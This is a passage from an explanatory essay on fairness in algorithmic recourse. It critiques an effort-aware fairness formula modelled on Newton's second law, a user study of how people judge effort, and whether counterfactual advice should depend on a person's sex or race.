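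The program met both requirements reasonably well. The changes on its menu worked for 99% and 100% of the two racial groups on Adult, for 98% and 92% of the two sexes on a criminal justice data set, and for 85% and 86% of the two sexes on an Alzheimer's data set. With only the group requirement, the Alzheimer's figures fell to about 61% for both sexes. A change that works for most people may not be especially good for any of them, and adding the individual requirement encourages a more varied menu.

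The individual requirement counts how many people have an option among the suggested changes, but it does not check that two similar people get similar advice, so it is weaker than it sounds. Some of the changes are also impossible to carry out, which means two groups can have equal access to advice that neither can use. In the criminal justice data, for example, a person's age at their latest arrest is treated as changeable, as are scores on a test of mental abilities in the Alzheimer's data.

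### Effort that people have already made

Suppose two loan applicants have identical current data, but one worked much harder to reach that point. They are equally far from approval, so every measure based on that data treats them alike. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that effort should mean what a person has already done, not the distance left to approval. They add that this distance changes whenever the lender changes its model, even though the person's history does not, and that it is undefined for people already approved.

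Their definition draws on the philosopher Olivier Massin, who prefers to understand effort as a force applied against resistance, and not as the use of a limited store of energy. Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a formula using Newton's second law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. Mass, or inertia, stands for disadvantages outside a person's control. Acceleration stands for how a feature such as income changes over time:

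effort = m × 1/(1 + e^(−a))

The second factor keeps the result positive. Without it, a fall in income would count as worse effort for a disadvantaged person than for a privileged one.

The first step in calculating a is to add up income over the years. Someone who earns $60,000, $90,000, $100,000 and $110,000 in four successive years has running totals of $60,000, $150,000, $250,000 and $360,000. These totals grow by $90,000, $100,000 and $110,000, so the growth increases by $10,000 each year. In units of $10,000, a is therefore 1, and the second factor is 0.73.

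This calculation does not depend on the first year's income, so someone whose income fell from $150,000 to $90,000 before rising to $100,000 and $110,000 gets the same score.

Inertia causes a larger problem. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to use childhood poverty, but their data did not include it, so they assigned each person the child poverty rate for their race, regardless of that person's own childhood. Dividing by the highest rate gives an m of 1 for Black people and 0.33 for White people. With the incomes above, a Black person's effort is 0.73 and a White person's is 0.24. A Black person whose income never changed gets 0.5, which is more than any White person can get, however fast their income grew.

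This also undermines one proposed use of the score, comparing a model's predictions for different races among people who made similar efforts, because there are no White people with scores above 0.33 to compare.

The analogy with physics has limits even with better data. The formula assumes no friction, but a person may work very hard just to keep her income steady through an illness or a recession. Her acceleration is zero, so the formula assigns her no more effort than someone who kept a steady income easily. It also counts a lucky promotion as effort. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that force cannot translate exactly into human effort and offer it as a productive metaphor.

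They tested part of the idea on 149 people in the US with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw charts covering four years, either of defendants' arrests or of households' incomes. They rated how much pairs of people differed in trend, in total and overall. They then assigned each person a fair risk score, for committing a violent crime or for missing a credit card payment. The table shows how strongly these judgments were correlated, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking:

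| | Arrests: trend | Arrests: total | Income: trend | Income: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Difference in fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trend mattered significantly more than total in every comparison. But participants may have used the trend to predict the future rather than to reward effort, since a household with a rising income is more likely to pay its bills. One participant wrote that the end of the chart was important as well as the trend, because that is when a bank would decide. The charts also left out people's backgrounds, so the experiment did not test inertia, the part of the formula meant to capture disadvantage.

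A refused applicant could use a score for her past effort to complain that the lender ignored her progress, but she couldn't use it to work out what would get her approved. The distance she still has to cover is more useful for that, even if L^p distance measures it poorly.

### Should advice depend on a person's group?

Methods such as C-CHVAE tailor their search to protected features, which can include sex or race. The argument for this is that the same recommendation can take more effort for some people than for others. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of telling all rejected students to retake a standardised test, which is a much greater burden for those who can't pay for tutoring and several attempts. A search that ignores such differences may recommend changes that rarely work for people like the applicant.

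The case against conditioning on group membership is that data about a group also reflect how others have treated it. If employers have kept women out of a well-paid trade, few women in the data will work in it. A generative model conditioned on sex then learns that the trade is unusual for a woman, and the search may never suggest it to her. In the earlier example of two groups in a latent space, the search could even report that a member of the poorer group had no option. Past exclusion then limits the advice, and if women follow that advice, the next data set will show the same pattern.

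Conditioning can also hide the difference in effort. When the lender approves everyone who earns at least £40,000, refused members of groups A and B are £4,000 and £8,000 short on average. If a model standardises income within each group, both average shortfalls become 0.8 in the latent space. An auditor who measured effort by latent distance would conclude that the groups were treated equally.

Leaving sex and race out of the search does not solve this, because occupation and working hours carry some of the same information. In the Adult case study, the advice differed sharply between twins even though the classifier never saw their sex or nationality.

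Conditioning on age prevents impossible records, such as a 30-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Conditioning on sex or race can exclude records that are missing from the data only because they are uncommon, such as a high income in a group with few high earners. For sex and race, a lender can ask the applicant about her actual limits rather than infer them from her group. It can also run the search once with each group's value and offer her all the valid changes it finds, using her actual sex or race when it checks each change with the classifier. Some of these changes will be harder for her than for members of the other group, but seeing them all lets her decide which to attempt.
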